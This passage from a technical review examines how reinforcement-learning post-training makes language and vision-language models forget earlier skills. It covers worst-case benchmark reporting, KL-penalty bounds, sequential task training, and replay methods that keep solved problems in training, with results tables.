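Suppose the restrictive model loses 6 points on long problems and 1 on short ones, while the other model loses 2 and 1. Then $C = -5 - (-1) = -4$. A negative value, together with shorter derivations, would support the hypothesis. If both models lost the same amount on long problems, restrictive constraints would not be the cause.

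Measuring $C$ precisely requires many problems. With 2,500 in each half and accuracy near 50%, the unpaired margin of error for $C$ is 3.9 points, so the analysis should compare the models problem by problem and use several training seeds. If $C$ were negative, the experimenter could ask the restrictive model to show every step. If its accuracy then recovered, that would mean the model could still do the mathematics but had stopped writing it out.

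### Larger losses in models that read images

The severe losses in *CFA* occurred in vision-language models, which accept images as well as text. The team trained Qwen3-VL models with 2, 4 and 8 billion parameters on one task at a time: medical textbook questions, grid navigation, or visual puzzles. After GRPO on the medical questions, the smallest model's accuracy at counting objects in pictures fell from 82.5% to 26.9%.

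Averages often hid such losses. In one navigation run, counting accuracy fell from 82.5% to 49.1%, but the average relative change across ten tests was +0.4%. The loss recurred when the run was repeated with three seeds, with counting accuracy averaging 48.6%. The team therefore recommends reporting the average change on the worst $k$ tests, for every $k$ from one up to the full set. But the worst change among ten noisy scores will look bad even if the model hasn't changed, so readers also need to know how large the worst drop is when the same model is tested twice.

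To explain the large losses, the team first looked at the trained models' written answers, where the reasoning was still fluent but no longer matched the picture. One model, asked to count waterlilies, listed the three that were there and then added a fourth that wasn't. Protecting only the weights of the image encoder helped little, so the problem seems to lie in how the language model uses visual information.

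They also point to the model's starting skill at the new task. The 2-billion-parameter model started with 3.5% accuracy on navigation and had to learn it almost from scratch. The 4-billion-parameter model started at 27.6% and lost at most 1.2% on any test. This fits the bell-curve simulation, in which reinforcement learning caused more forgetting when the new task was far from anything the model already did. But the 8-billion-parameter model started at 28.7% and still lost 15.0% on its worst test. Across all nine combinations of task and model size, the correlation between starting skill and retention was 0.395, with a 95% interval of roughly −0.37 to +0.84.

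Memorisation may explain why training on the medical questions did so much damage despite the models' better start. Supervised training reached 95 to 100% accuracy on them, which suggests a model can learn to associate images and questions with answers without much reasoning. The team thinks the models learned the same shortcuts during reinforcement learning.

These results don't show that images themselves make forgetting worse, because the text-only experiments used different models and tasks. Most of the text benchmarks were also multiple-choice, while the image tests allowed long written answers, and Joshi and colleagues found that performance drops most on written answers. Length limits also caused part of some of the losses. On ScreenSpot, which asks a model to locate items on a screen, one model's score fell from 76.3% to 48.0%, but 16.8% of its answers reached the token limit.

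### Several tasks in a row

The usual KL penalty applies only to the training prompts, so it may not limit changes in the model's responses to prompts from earlier tasks. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* argues that the penalty therefore protects old abilities only if the old and new prompts are similar enough.

The paper's bound on forgetting, described earlier for whole answers, also has a version for individual tokens. If old-task scores have a range of $B$ and answers can be up to $H$ tokens long, the average score can change by at most

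$$B\sqrt{\tfrac{H}{2}\,\overline{\mathrm{KL}}_{\text{old}}},$$

where $\overline{\mathrm{KL}}_{\text{old}}$ is the average divergence per token on old prompts. At 0.0001 per token, the limit is 4.5 points for 40-token answers and 14.1 points for 400-token answers. The actual loss may be far smaller, but the guarantee is weaker for long derivations than for short replies.

To test whether models forget during reinforcement learning in practice, the researchers trained Qwen3-VL models on medical questions, navigation, mathematics with diagrams, visual puzzles and financial charts, in that order. The table gives results for the 4-billion-parameter model. The first column of scores shows average accuracy across the five tasks, with each task tested immediately after the model learned it, and the second shows the average when all five were tested at the end. The last column covers eleven outside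 benchmarks, on which the model averaged 59.5 before this training. GSPO is a variant of GRPO that clips changes to whole answers instead of single tokens.

| Method | After each task | At the end | Outside benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 62.8 | 40.3 | 44.9 |
| GRPO | 59.3 | 48.5 | 53.1 |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 58.7 | 52.2 | – |
| GSPO | 70.1 | 55.9 | 50.9 |
| CPO | 69.7 | 67.3 | 64.3 |

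GRPO caused about half as much forgetting as SFT, but scores still fell by 10.9 points on average. That average includes the last task, which the model had no chance to forget. The loss on the other four averaged 13.6 points. On the outside benchmarks, scores for mathematics with images mostly stayed stable after GRPO, but scores on questions about real-world photographs fell from 68.2% to 47.6%.

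Lai and colleagues had found much less forgetting when they trained a model on seven tasks in a row. The researchers think this is because those datasets were two to seven years older than the model, which had probably seen similar material in pretraining. Their own tasks date from May to October 2025, and the starting model generally gave the correct answers a lower probability.

Their results with the usual KL penalty are mixed, although they conclude that it fails to reduce forgetting and makes the model learn less. With the penalty, the 4-billion-parameter model scored only 0.7 points lower immediately after training, and its final accuracy was 3.7 points higher. The 2-billion-parameter model's final accuracy was 2.0 points lower with the penalty, mainly because the model had learned less.

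CPO, the paper's own method, penalises further changes to the weights that moved most during earlier tasks. It worked very well here, but when *CFA* adapted it to a single task, its worst loss was 64.7%.

Developers who train a model on mathematics and then on constraints are in a similar position, although text models may lose less. Nvidia's instruction stage could repair the damage RLHF had done to instruction following because it trained that skill. If constraint training comes last, no later stage will repair a loss in mathematics, so developers need to test the model's mathematics after the final stage.

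### Solutions that stop being sampled

A model can also forget parts of a task while it is still training on that task. Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training*, trace this to the way on-policy training chooses its own data. With rewards of 0 and 1, a prompt provides a signal only if its group contains both a success and a failure. For a success rate $p$ and $G$ answers, the chance of this is

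$$1 - p^G - (1-p)^G.$$

Suppose updates from other prompts lower the success rate on one problem from 30% to 2%. With eight answers per group, the chance of a training signal from that problem falls from 94% to 15%. If the success rate falls to almost zero, the model almost never writes a correct solution for the reward to reinforce, so it has little chance of recovering even though the set of prompts hasn't changed.

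Shen and colleagues measure this by comparing each test problem's current success rate with the best rate reached at any earlier checkpoint. The average shortfall is the unrecovered loss. When Qwen3-8B-Base trained on competition mathematics, its gains added up to 28.2 points, but it had lost 17.5 of them by the end. An ordinary accuracy curve would show only the net gain of 10.7 points. Noise can inflate both the total gains and the unrecovered loss, because the best of several noisy scores tends to be an overestimate.

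They then tested whether data order matters by saving successful answers from GRPO runs and using them for SFT, either in the order the model had written them or shuffled. In all six comparisons, unrecovered loss was larger with the original order, by 1.8 to 8.1 points. This complicates the case for on-policy data, since on-policy training produces answers in the order that caused more forgetting.

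Their remedy is to store correct answers during training and replay them through a small SFT term that keeps those answers likely. The replay favours prompts that the model has recently struggled with. In the table, each arrow runs from standard reinforcement learning to the same training with replay. In the letter arithmetic puzzles, the model must work out which digit each letter stands for.

| Task | Model | Unrecovered loss | Accuracy, one attempt | Solved within 64 attempts |
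|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles | Qwen2.5-3B | 5.7 → 2.4 | 93.4 → 96.6 | 98.0 → 100.0 |
| Letter arithmetic | Qwen2.5-3B | 0.2 → 1.7 | 31.8 → 58.6 | 31.8 → 59.4 |
| Mathematics | Qwen2.5-3B | 9.6 → 3.4 | 23.1 → 25.5 | 54.0 → 62.7 |
| Mathematics | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 7.7 → 1.7 | 19.7 → 19.9 | 42.7 → 57.8 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3-8B-Base | 17.5 → 4.5 | 34.4 → 41.3 | 68.8 → 75.5 |
| Coding | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 7.9 → 4.1 | 63.0 → 65.2 | 70.3 → 83.7 |
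| Coding | Qwen2.5-3B | 6.3 → 3.2 | 66.7 → 67.0 | 80.0 → 83.5 |
| Coding | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 9.1 → 6.6 | 60.5 → 59.6 | 69.8 → 77.9 |

Replay reduced forgetting in every row except letter arithmetic, where the model had little to forget under standard training because it stopped improving within 150 steps. By then, the share of training prompts that provided a signal was falling rapidly to zero. Replay kept more prompts useful and nearly doubled the final accuracy. In mathematics and coding, replay helped more with how many problems a model could solve within 64 attempts than with its accuracy on a single attempt.

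Higher learning rates made the problem worse. In one mathematics experiment, standard training collapsed at rates of 3e-6 and 6e-6, while training with replay remained stable. Most of the instruction-following runs described earlier used 1e-6 or less, which may be why they didn't collapse in this way.

### Solved problems that slip back

Training also doesn't protect a model from forgetting problems it always solves, because a group of answers that are all correct provides no training signal. In *Learning to Solve, Forgetting to Retain*, Qin, Yang and colleagues (2026) call a problem mastered when every sampled answer is correct. While training the vision-language model Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, they rechecked mastered problems and found at least one wrong answer in 269 of 1,275 checks (about 21%).

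This figure alone is weak evidence of forgetting. If a model's chance of solving a problem stays at 97%, and it passes one check of eight answers, it will still fail the next check 22% of the time. Better evidence comes from an experiment in which Qin and colleagues delayed the review of mastered problems by 5, 10, 20 or 40 steps. The longer the delay, the further the model's success rate on those problems fell below that of a model that reviewed them immediately.

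The method puts problems the model has mastered in a queue and has the model write new answers to them, instead of training on stored ones. These reviews make up about 2% of training prompts and raised GRPO's average on eight image-and-text benchmarks from 60.3 to 64.1. On text-only mathematics, Qwen2.5-7B-Math averaged 52.6 with reviews and 51.4 with a method that replays stored answers, but there was no plain GRPO run for comparison.

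Instruction training could lose rare skills in the same way. Suppose a model occasionally satisfies the IFBench constraint to write twice as many statements as questions. Updates from easier constraints could make such answers so rare that an all-or-nothing reward never reinforces them again. Partial credit makes this less likely, as long as answers still earn different rewards. Hindsight replay also provides a signal when every answer fails, but it draws on current failures and does not preserve earlier successes. Recording success rates for each type of constraint at every checkpoint would show any losses that a single IFEval score could hide.

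Replaying successful answers to instructions might not protect mathematical ability, because those answers may contain no maths. To protect it, the stored answers would need to include correct maths solutions, which the starting model could write before constraint training begins.
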